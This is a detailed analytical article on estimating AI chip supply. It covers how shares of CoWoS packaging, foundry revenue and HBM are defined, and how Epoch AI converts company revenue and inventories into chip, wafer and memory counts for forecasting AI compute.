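| 875,000 at all companies | Year-end rate for twelve months, 2.04 million | 43% |
| 680,000 at TSMC | TSMC's average capacity, 1.14 million | 60% |
| 650,000 of CoWoS-L | All wafers listed as CoWoS-L, 790,000 | 82% |
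| 95,000 of CoWoS-S | All wafers listed as CoWoS-S, 420,000 | 23% |

Nvidia's share changes little whether the total covers one supplier or all of them, as long as Nvidia's wafers are counted at the same suppliers. It depends far more on the process variant. At TSMC alone, Nvidia has only about 6% of the CoWoS-S wafers, because Broadcom uses most of them. A shortage of CoWoS-S would barely affect Nvidia's newest accelerators, the B300 and Rubin, which use CoWoS-L, but it could delay the older H200. In the note's forecast, the H200 needs 75,000 wafers, the same as the number of CoWoS-S wafers listed for Nvidia at Amkor.

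When a report gives a monthly capacity figure, it is easy to mistake the period it covers. In *AI算力瓶颈松动？*, 卜 describes TrendForce's range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers as TSMC's average monthly capacity in 2026, but most other estimates give a similar figure for the end of the year. If 130,000 is the average, TSMC can process 1.56 million wafers in 2026, and Nvidia's 850,000 would be 54% of them. If TSMC grows steadily from 65,000 and reaches 130,000 only in December, the total is 1.17 million and Nvidia's share is 73%.

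A new line's output can also be far below its capacity. Chan and colleagues expect TSMC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of SoIC, its chip-stacking process, in 2027, but to produce only 30,000 a month, partly because approving the equipment takes six months or more. They expect AMD to use 60,000 SoIC wafers that year, which is 11% of twelve months' capacity at 45,000 a month and 17% of production.

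Demand and supply are harder to separate. Chan and colleagues call their customer estimates "allocation" in the table's heading and "demand" in its last line. The two would be equal only if every customer received what it wanted. Suppose customers ask for 100 wafers, the supplier can process 80, and Nvidia asks for 60 and gets 50. Nvidia then accounts for 60% of demand and 62.5% of supply. Dividing its request by the total supply would give 75%, which is neither its share of demand nor its share of supply.

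### Who has booked CoWoS

The Morgan Stanley note breaks down CoWoS by the company that books it. The figures are estimates and cover all packaging suppliers.

| Company that books | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 200,000 | 425,000 | 875,000 | 62% | 59% |
| Broadcom | 68,000 | 85,000 | 290,000 | 12% | 20% |
| AMD, including its Xilinx division | 50,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 10% | 9% |
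| Amazon, directly or through the design firm Alchip | 16,000 | 65,000 | 88,000 | 9% | 6% |
| MediaTek | None listed | None listed | 40,000 | None listed | 3% |
| Everyone else | 36,000 | 45,000 | 46,000 | 7% | 3% |
| Total | 370,000 | 690,000 | 1,479,000 | 100% | 100% |

Google is missing from the list although it is one of the largest users. Broadcom and MediaTek help design its accelerators, called TPUs, and book the packaging. Chan and colleagues expect TPUs to need 265,000 wafers in 2026, or 18% of the total. Estimating Google's future computing power requires that figure, while Broadcom's 20% is more useful for forecasting Broadcom's sales. The note puts Amazon's Trainium accelerators at 100,000 wafers, 12,000 more than Amazon's row shows. The difference is probably in the bookings of Marvell, another design partner.

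Nvidia's share fell by three percentage points between 2025 and 2026 even though its wafer volume more than doubled. A share can also hide a large change in volume when analysts revise a forecast, as Morgan Stanley's successive estimates show.

| Date of estimate | Year covered | Nvidia | All customers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2026 | 595,000 | 1 million | 60% |
| May 2026 | 2026 | 875,000 | 1.479 million | 59% |
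| July 2026 | 2026 | 780,000 | 1.384 million | 56% |
| July 2026 | 2027 | 1.2 million | 2.682 million | 45% |

The first estimate comes from SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By the following May, Nvidia's expected volume had risen by 47%, but its share had hardly changed because the total had risen by 48%. A forecaster who tracked only the share of "about 60%" would have missed Nvidia's extra 280,000 wafers, enough for about 3.9 million accelerators at the 14 per wafer that Chan and colleagues assume for the B300.

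The July 2026 figures come from 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, which puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS at more than half but gives worldwide demand as the total. In these estimates, Nvidia's share drops to 45% in 2027 while its volume grows by 54%. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain share because of demand for processors that run AI agents. Many of the additional wafers will therefore carry server processors, so a company's share of CoWoS can fall without its share of AI accelerators falling.

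### TSMC's share of the foundry market

Research firms publish market shares for TSMC that range from about 40% to 75%, mainly because they define the market differently. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The $53.49 billion in the title covers the ten largest foundries, and TSMC's $40.2 billion is 75% of that. A 72.5% share implies a total of about $55.4 billion, which presumably includes smaller foundries.

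Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC at 73% of what it calls the pure-foundry market in the same quarter, and 75% in the next. Counterpoint gives Samsung 6.9% and TrendForce gives it 5.9%, which may be partly because they appear to count Samsung's work differently. Counterpoint's earlier tables include work that Samsung's foundry does for its own chip business, while TrendForce says its Samsung figure excludes System LSI, the division that designs those chips.

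Counterpoint Research's *Global Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23% YoY in Q1 2026* (2026) also measures a much wider market, which includes packaging and testing companies, makers of photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits), and companies other than memory makers that manufacture their own chips, such as Intel. This market was worth $86 billion in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce puts TSMC's revenue in that quarter at $35.86 billion, which is 72% of TrendForce's narrow market and about 42% of Counterpoint's wide one. Zeng, using a definition similar to the wide one, expected TSMC to have 44% for all of 2026.

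Sources that agree on TSMC's 2025 revenue can give very different market shares because they define the market differently, and a reader who didn't know about the two definitions might think TSMC had lost half its market. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* cites Counterpoint for a 38% share of a $320 billion "global semiconductor foundry market", which implies TSMC revenue of about $122 billion. That revenue is 72% of TrendForce's 2025 total for the ten largest foundries, which SemiMedia reports as $169.5 billion.

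The wide definition has an advantage for studying packaging. Counterpoint lists CoWoS among the reasons for TSMC's growth in the pure-foundry market, so TSMC's 75% share seems to include its packaging revenue, but the pure-foundry market excludes the revenue of specialist packaging companies such as ASE. Neither definition measures TSMC's share of AI chips, because both markets also include chips for phones, cars and many other products.

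### Shares of HBM

A supplier's HBM share can be a share of revenue or of the amount of memory shipped, measured in bits. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, their shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) specifies that Samsung's 33% is a share of revenue.

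Accelerator output depends on bits, since each B300 needs 288 gigabytes whatever Nvidia pays. A supplier's share of bits can differ from its share of revenue when suppliers charge different prices. Suppose one supplier ships 40% of the bits, all newer HBM4, and its rivals ship the rest, all older HBM3E. If HBM4 costs 50% more per bit, the first supplier gets 50% of the revenue. Relative prices have also been changing. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM3E had become cheaper and that HBM4 was late.

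The measures sometimes give similar results. SK hynix cites Counterpoint for a 62% share of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 64% in Counterpoint's own table. But the gap may not stay this small. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports a UBS forecast that Samsung will ship 41% of HBM bits in 2027 and SK hynix 39%. Comparing that 41% with Samsung's 33% in 2026 would mistake a change of measure for growth.

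Estimates can disagree even when they use the same measure. 권 also reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33% from the previous quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, up 11%. Those growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, so Samsung would already have been close behind. Counterpoint put Samsung's revenue for that quarter at only two-thirds of SK Hynix's. If Counterpoint is right about the second quarter and Bernstein is right about growth, SK Hynix was still ahead in the third. Bernstein inferred sales indirectly, from South Korean export statistics for the regions where the two companies have plants.

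SK Hynix's share of all DRAM fell from 39% to 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, but the market grew by 385%. If both figures refer to revenue, SK Hynix's DRAM sales roughly tripled. The claim that OpenAI had taken 40% of the world's DRAM did not account for future growth.

### Nvidia's share of AI chips

Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs, the type of accelerator that it and AMD sell to many customers. Its share is much smaller if the market includes custom chips, which cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for their own data centers. The Morgan Stanley note estimates 2026 production for the main products of both types. The shares in the table come from adding up the note's accelerator figures, without Nvidia's Vera processors and networking chips.

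| Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Accelerators, GPUs only | 93% |
| Accelerators, including custom chips | 59% |
| CoWoS wafers for all these accelerators | 62% |
| HBM in all these accelerators | 62% |
| Spending on their logic wafers | 58% |

Including custom chips lowers Nvidia's share by 34 percentage points. Counting chips, wafers or memory gives Nvidia a similar total share, but only because the differences between its products happen to balance out. In the note's forecast, 75,000 CoWoS wafers hold about 2.0 million H200s, while 260,000 wafers hold about 2.1 million of the much larger Rubin accelerators. If Nvidia made no H200s in 2026, its share of accelerators would fall from 59% to 53%, but its share of wafers would fall only from 62% to 59%.

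The 59% may also be too high, because the products listed in the note add up to 2.8 million fewer units than its stated total. If all the missing units were rivals' accelerators, Nvidia's share would be about 50%. The list also leaves out accelerators that the foundry SMIC makes for Chinese companies.

Nvidia's share of sales is probably much higher than its share of units, because it charges a large profit margin and cloud companies don't sell most of their custom chips. If an Nvidia accelerator cost three times as much as the average rival, a 59% share of units would be an 81% share of spending. An accurate claim that Nvidia has 80 or 90% of the AI chip market can therefore be a poor guide to its share of the world's computing power.

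### How an error in a share spreads

Researchers sometimes use a company's share to estimate the size of a whole market, which passes any error in the share on to the total. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, does this in a study of how many AI systems with mind-like traits might exist by 2050. He starts with 3.5 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold. He assumes that these were 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia had 80% of the world's, so world output is

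3.5 million ÷ (0.75 × 0.80) = 5.8 million Blackwell-equivalent chips.

Shiller gives the result as about 5 million and calls it a very rough estimate. He bases the 80% on Nvidia's share of wafer production and its market position, but applies it to computing power. Nvidia's share of CoWoS wafers in 2025 is 62% in Morgan Stanley's figures, so 60% is a plausible alternative. Using 60% raises the estimate of world output by a third, to 7.8 million.

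The error is much larger for everyone other than Nvidia. Nvidia's output is 4.7 million chips in both calculations. If that is an 80% share, everyone else makes 1.2 million chips, and if it is a 60% share, they make 3.1 million, or 2.7 times as many. Someone using this method to estimate how many chips Google and Amazon have could be badly wrong even if the world total were roughly right.

The 80% could still be correct as a share of computing power. If Nvidia made 60% of the chips, each would need to do about 2.7 times as much work as the average rival chip for Nvidia to have 80% of the total. How much work a chip does relative to another depends on the type of arithmetic. In Shiller's table of chip specifications, Nvidia's B200 performs 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the older H100, but only two-thirds as many 64-bit operations.

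The range can widen quickly when several inputs are uncertain. If the Blackwell chips were between 65 and 85% of Nvidia's capacity, and Nvidia had between 60 and 90% of the world's, total output could be anywhere from 4.6 million to 9.0 million. The estimate also depends on the unit. If the 3.5 million were dies, as in Jensen Huang's later count of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, there would be half as many accelerators.

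An error of a third hardly matters for Shiller's conclusions, because he considers it possible that anything from 0.001% to 10% of the world's computing power will run digital minds, a 10,000-fold range. The same error matters more for a forecast of AI chips over the next year or two. Shiller cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubles every 10 months. At that pace, capacity grows by a third in about four months.

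### Questions to ask about a share

A reader who can't answer most of these questions should use the customer's volume, if the source gives one, and ignore the percentage.

- Does the total cover one supplier or all of them, and does the customer's volume cover the same suppliers?
- Which processes or products does the total include? For CoWoS, does it include similar packaging from other companies, and for AI chips, does it include custom designs?
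- Is the total what suppliers could make, what they did make, or what customers asked for?
- Is it a rate on a particular date or a total for a period, and does the customer's volume cover the same period?
- Is the unit wafers, chips, bits, money or computing power?
- Is the customer the company that books the capacity or the one that will use the chips?
- When did each number originate, and has either changed since?

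## Estimating production from revenue and components

To check a claim about a customer's share of capacity, a forecaster needs the customer's volume, which chip designers rarely publish. Epoch AI estimates these volumes from figures that companies do publish, and maintains two linked datasets. The *Methodology* for AI Chip Sales explains how Epoch AI converts revenue into numbers of chips, and the *Methodology* for AI Chip Components explains how it works back from those chips to the wafers, packaging and memory in them. Because the calculation starts from sales, inflated orders don't affect it. But it depends on many assumptions about prices, yields and timing, and some have turned out to be wrong.

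### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with quarterly "compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment, and removes 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest between products, mostly using what managers say on earnings calls, and divides each product's revenue by its average price.

Suppose Nvidia reports $40 billion of compute revenue for a quarter, and 97% of it comes from hardware. If two-thirds of the hardware revenue comes from B300s and one-third from B200s, then at Epoch's central prices of $43,000 and $37,000, Nvidia has sold about 600,000 B300s and 350,000 B200s. Across Epoch's price ranges, the total could be between about 840,000 and 1.07 million. An error in the split matters much less here because the two prices are close. If each product brought in half the hardware revenue, the total would be less than 3% higher.

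Nvidia doesn't publish prices, and it sells some accelerators inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. The best direct evidence of that revenue is Jensen Huang's statement in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion and suspects that Huang was rounding.

Estimating Google's chip production takes more steps because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch attributes about $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get the price. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% gross margin ($5,000 ÷ 0.4), but for $10,000 at a 50% margin.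 At the lower price, the same money would buy 25% more chips.

AMD reports revenue from accelerators and server processors as a single figure, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split. For Amazon, Epoch relies mainly on the company's February 2026 statement that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch says that most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that it is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

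### From chips to components

A chip sold in April may have used packaging capacity in February, so Epoch AI moves part of each quarter's sales to the previous quarter in its components dataset. It assigns 77% of logic wafers to the previous quarter because the 10-week lag between finishing a wafer and selling the chip is 10/13 of a quarter. For packaging and memory, which have an eight-week lag, it assigns two-thirds.

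It then converts units into components with three formulas:

Logic wafers = units ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = (units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte) ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package destroys the dies and memory inside it.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 520,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025. Each contains two logic dies of roughly 800 square millimetres and 192 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's cost model for the chip uses a central estimate of 60% for die yield, a memory price of $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 65 to 95%. The table uses a packaging yield of 80% and assumes that a logic wafer has room for about 62 dies, enough for 31 B200s, and that a CoWoS wafer holds 16 packages.

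| Component | Calculation | Total | Part used in the last quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 520,000 ÷ (31 × 0.60 × 0.80) | 35,000 | 27,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 520,000 ÷ (16 × 0.80) | 41,000 | 27,000 |
| HBM | 520,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.80 | $1.87 billion | $1.25 billion |

At $17,000 per wafer, these assumptions give a logic cost of $914 per chip before packaging losses, close to the $900 in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, also by Epoch. A packaging yield of 95% instead of 80% would lower all three totals by 16%. A die yield of 40% instead of 60% would require 50% more logic wafers but no more packaging or memory.

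### Unsold chips

Revenue doesn't include chips that a company has made but not sold. To count those, Epoch AI uses the inventories of Nvidia and AMD. Companies record inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divides the inventory's value by what a chip costs to make. For a B200, dividing by the selling price would make the count almost six times too low.

Unfinished goods need another assumption, because some have used only logic wafers while others have also used memory and packaging. Epoch assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished accelerators had reached packaging, because testing and cutting out the dies take much less time than the later steps.

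Export controls left Nvidia with unusually large stocks of finished chips. It wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory after the US restricted sales to China in April 2025. Dividing that by the estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of the number affected. Epoch assumes that Nvidia completed them between December 2024 and April 2025. It also adds the roughly 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported, and assumes that Nvidia completed 45% of them in the third quarter of 2025, though the timing of the H200s is mostly guesswork.

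At about 27 chips per CoWoS wafer, the two stocks together used around 50,000 wafers. That equals 13% of the packaging that Epoch estimates Nvidia used in 2025, although some of the H20s were packaged in late 2024. An estimate based only on sales would have missed this production. When Nvidia sells the chips later, the same method could overstate production in the quarter of the sale. Nvidia's H200 sales to China in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of its production that year.

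The same conversions can help check whether H200 exports meet the condition that they not divert capacity from US customers, a use that Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* lists for its dataset. Making 100,000 new H200s would take about 3,700 CoWoS wafers, enough for nearly 60,000 B200s.

### Estimating total supply

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component separately. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated wafer price, then divides the result by TSMC's share of world capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90% of the capacity, world supply is about 445,000. At $17,000 a wafer, the low end of Epoch's range, world supply would be about 524,000.

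For packaging, Epoch interpolates between analysts' year-end estimates of CoWoS capacity, so any error in those estimates carries over into its results. Its end-of-2026 figure, 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, is already below most of the recent estimates, but this doesn't affect its 2025 results.

Epoch estimates total HBM revenue by dividing one supplier's revenue by its market share. If Micron sells $2 billion of HBM in a quarter and has 21% of the market, the whole market is worth $9.5 billion, but if its share is really 18%, the market is worth $11.1 billion. Epoch takes the shares from Counterpoint Research, whose figures differ from other firms' estimates, and checks that the quarterly estimates add up to the annual market totals Micron has given, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. It considers the annual totals more reliable than any single quarter's estimate.

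The B200s sold in early 2025 used about 3% of the world's advanced logic wafers in the last quarter of 2024, but 17% of its HBM and roughly 25% of its CoWoS capacity.

### Results for 2025

| Component | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | About 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | About 87% |
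| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | About 90% |

Nvidia's HBM share rose the most, partly because a B300 has more than three times as much memory as an H100. The four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for 60% of the 2025 total.

Epoch's earlier summary of the research gives slightly different shares for the four designers: over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM, and about 12% for logic. Most of the gap in logic seems to come from the denominator. The methodology's quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million logic wafers for calendar 2025. The summary instead compares chips sold in 2025 with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, when supply was lower. Ten percent of the first total and 12% of the second are both around 400,000 wafers. The summary also assumes that half of Nvidia's unfinished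 chips had reached packaging, compared with 70% in the methodology.

### What limited output

Advanced logic factories were also busy in 2025, but most of their customers made phones, computers and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that an AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid those customers. A designer couldn't get more packaging or HBM this way, because AI chips already used nearly all of both. With a 10% share of logic and an 87% share of packaging, the four designers could in principle have taken ten times as many wafers, but only 15% more packaging before the industry had to build new lines.

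Evidence from the H100 period supports this account. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had ordered logic wafers well before it needed them, and that TSMC would store the wafers until there was enough packaging capacity. A designer wouldn't normally stockpile finished wafers if logic were the scarcest component.

The limit on production appears to have moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but 83 to 86% for the rest of 2025, as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from less than 70% throughout 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. New chips needed more memory, while US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had been taking a large part of the supply.

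The four designers' 97% share of HBM supply includes memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators account for 70 to 80% of Nvidia's inventory, that about half of their raw materials are HBM, and that Nvidia acquired 70% of this HBM in the last quarter. With a raw materials balance of $3.8 billion, these assumptions give about $1 billion of unused memory bought that quarter, or 9% of the quarter's supply. Without it, the designers' share would be 88%, not far above their 84% share of packaging, so the figures alone don't prove that memory was the tighter limit by then. However, SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and Nvidia had good reason to stockpile a component it expected to be scarce.

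In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027. It also expected advanced logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia moved to 3-nanometre chips and AI took a larger share of the wafers.

### Checks against other estimates

Several analysts have published figures for the same quantities. The table compares them with Epoch's, and adds the Morgan Stanley estimate of Nvidia's packaging.

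| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) | 8% higher |
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) | 3% lower |
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 377,000 | 425,000 (Morgan Stanley) | 11% lower |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) | 6% higher |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JPMorgan, all Broadcom chips) | 16% lower |
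| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) | 1 point higher |
| AMD's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) | 3 points lower |

The estimates agree well but aren't fully independent. Epoch bases its CoWoS capacity partly on figures from TrendForce and SemiWiki, then cites SemiWiki's shares for AMD and Google to support its own. It also takes several chip prices from SemiAnalysis. JPMorgan doesn't publish its method, and its analysts may well talk to the same suppliers as other analysts. The comparison with SemiAnalysis's wafer count is more useful, because Epoch derived its own number from TSMC's revenue. Epoch suggests that the average 3-nanometre wafer may have cost more than the $20,000 it assumed.

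Companies' own statements provide a stronger test. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, while Huang's count implies 3 million. For Hopper, Epoch estimated 4.3 million, compared with Nvidia's 4 million, but the Hopper result partly reflects an adjustment. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed a coding error in January 2026, found that the corrected total seemed to exceed Nvidia's, and raised their price assumptions to reduce it.

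Epoch made a much larger error with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It had estimated about 2.5 million, and wrote in its January dataset that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million. Amazon then reported 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate by 44% in March.

### The unexplained remainder

Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' use from total supply and labels the remainder "Other". In 2025 this was 13% of CoWoS and 10% of HBM. Epoch's *AI Chip Components* warns against treating it as spare capacity, because it also contains other companies' chips, partners' stocks and errors in the model. Those errors can be large relative to the remainder. If supply is 645,000 CoWoS wafers and the four designers use an estimated 561,000, the remainder is 84,000. If their true use were 5% higher, the remainder would be only about 56,000, so the estimate of 84,000 would be 50% too high.

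A sharp change in the remainder can still be informative. The HBM remainder reached 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, just before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that December. If each stack held 16 gigabytes at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or more than half of the remainder. In the next quarter, the remainder fell to 15%. Chinese stockpiling explains the rise and fall well, although the estimated value of the shipments depends on Epoch's assumption about stack size.

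### The 2026 revision of Google's chips

Estimates of computing power depend on the mix of chip generations as well as the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts said that Google switches to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised its estimates of the number of TPUs by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, but raised its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

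Moving spending from Google's older TPU v5e chips to the newer v6e lowers the number of units but roughly triples their total computing power, which explains the difference. At Epoch's prices, $1 billion could buy Google about 370,000 v5e chips, with the computing power of about 73,000 H100s, or 246,000 v6e chips, with that of about 229,000 H100s. Google publishes little about its product mix, so a similar revision could happen again.

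### Trade statistics and known data centers

Customs statistics could provide a check that doesn't depend on what companies tell investors. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's HBM in South Korea, and TSMC packages most of it in Taiwan, so South Korean memory exports to Taiwan should roughly follow accelerator production. At $15 per gigabyte, $1 billion of HBM would be enough for about 230,000 B300s, before packaging losses. But customs categories can include other memory chips. If these made up a fifth of $1 billion in exports, the remaining HBM would be enough for only about 185,000 B300s. A rise in memory prices would also look like a rise in volume, and South Korean exports leave out the HBM that Micron makes elsewhere.

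Taiwan's server exports are a less direct measure of chip production. They include ordinary servers, and the value of an AI server covers processors, networking parts and cooling as well as accelerators. Manufacturers also assemble some servers in Mexico and the United States. The Taiwanese figures can show a sudden change in shipments, but estimating the number of accelerators from them would take as many assumptions as Epoch's revenue method. The South Korean data seem more promising, and Bernstein has already used them to estimate HBM sales.

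Researchers can also count the chips in data centers they know about. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected public information on 500 large AI systems built since 2019. They found about 830,000 H100s and H200s in confirmed systems, and estimated that Nvidia had made between 2.5 and 4.5 million by the end of 2024. Epoch's sales estimates add up to about 3.6 million for the same period, so the confirmed systems contained roughly 23% of them. Across all types of chip, Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

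Such a count gives a minimum. It would rule out a claim that Nvidia had made only 500,000 H100s, but it can't distinguish 2.5 million from 4.5 million. It is even less useful for TPUs, because Google has little reason to publicise its systems. The researchers found only 95,000 TPUs. They cite a report that Google made about 2 million in 2023, twice Epoch's estimate for that year, and the count is consistent with either figure. Several of the paper's authors also work at Epoch, although the evidence about data centers is largely separate from the revenue data.

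Scaling up from known sites can overestimate the total, as it did for Amazon's Trainium2. Using satellite images and company statements, Epoch AI estimated that two large campuses held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025, which was compatible with Amazon's total of 1.4 million. But when Epoch scaled up by guessing what fraction of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held, its model gave a central estimate of 1.9 million for the total.

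### Huawei

Huawei's production is harder to estimate than that of any of the American designers. Huawei doesn't publish revenue for its Ascend accelerators, so researchers can't estimate production by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI mostly compares other people's estimates instead. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, disclosed that it made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025, which gives researchers a firm starting point.

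| Source | Huawei's output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 (152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C) |
| Bernstein | 700,000 (350,000 of each) |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 of the 910C |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | About 800,000 (200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C) |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had obtained logic dies from TSMC and imported HBM before the US tightened its controls. If about 600,000 of its accelerators in 2025 used imported parts, a domestic figure of 200,000 and a total of 800,000 could both be right. In that case, Huawei's output could fall once its imported parts ran out, unless Chinese factories made replacements.

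The sources may also have had different motives. US officials had reason to prefer a low number, because it would be evidence that their export controls were working. Epoch chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because that firm published far more detail than the others. SemiAnalysis's number was a projection, however, and although detail makes an estimate easier to examine, its assumptions may still be wrong.

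Epoch AI converts its estimate into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. If Huawei made only 200,000 accelerators, the total would be around 150,000 H100-equivalents even if they were all 910Cs, far below that range. The range therefore describes the uncertainty only for someone who already accepts the higher estimates. In the dataset's notes, Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

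### The world total

The error matters much less for the global total. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so Huawei accounted for at most about 5% of them. The cumulative total was about 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

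When Epoch released the sales data in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The total has since risen, even though the cut to Trainium2 removed about 740,000. Much of the increase probably comes from the last two months of 2025, which the first version didn't cover for Nvidia.

The 20 million includes chips that customers had received but not yet installed, and doesn't subtract those they had retired. It leaves out chips from smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It is also nearly a year old. Epoch AI estimates that new installed capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. At the same growth rate, customers would have added more computing power in 2026 than in all previous years combined.

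## How to weight the evidence in a forecast of AI compute

Sales figures can show roughly how many AI chips companies made last year. A forecast for 2027 also has to use reservations, capacity plans and announcements, which describe chips that don't exist yet. A forecaster can combine this evidence in five steps:

1. Place each report at its stage of commitment, from a customer's forecast to a running machine.
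2. Remove double counting.
3. Multiply each volume by the fraction likely to become chips, and spread the result over time.
4. Cap the total at what the scarcest component allows.
5. Repeat the calculation with many values for the uncertain inputs, to get a range.

### From reports to expected deliveries

Reports often leave unclear what stage a deal has reached. Wang (2026), in *AI fuels OSAT pricing power as chip packaging orders fill through 2027*, writes that chip designers have locked in capacity at packaging subcontractors and that "order visibility" extends beyond 2027. Locking in capacity suggests a reservation, but "visibility" can also refer to forecasts that customers share with suppliers. Deals tend to sound firmer each time somebody repeats them, so when the stage is unclear, it is safer to assume the earlier one.

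The same chip can appear in reports about several companies. Suppose an AI lab announces a plan for 300,000 accelerators. A cloud company orders 400,000 from Nvidia, 250,000 for the lab and 150,000 for other customers. Nvidia reserves packaging for 1 million, including those 400,000. The three figures add up to 1.7 million, but Nvidia has packaging for only 1 million. The simplest solution is to take the total from one layer of the supply chain, preferably the companies that book the scarcest component, and use the other reports only to divide that total among users. The forecast would then assign the lab 250,000 of the 1 million, because no order covers the other 50,000 in its announcement.

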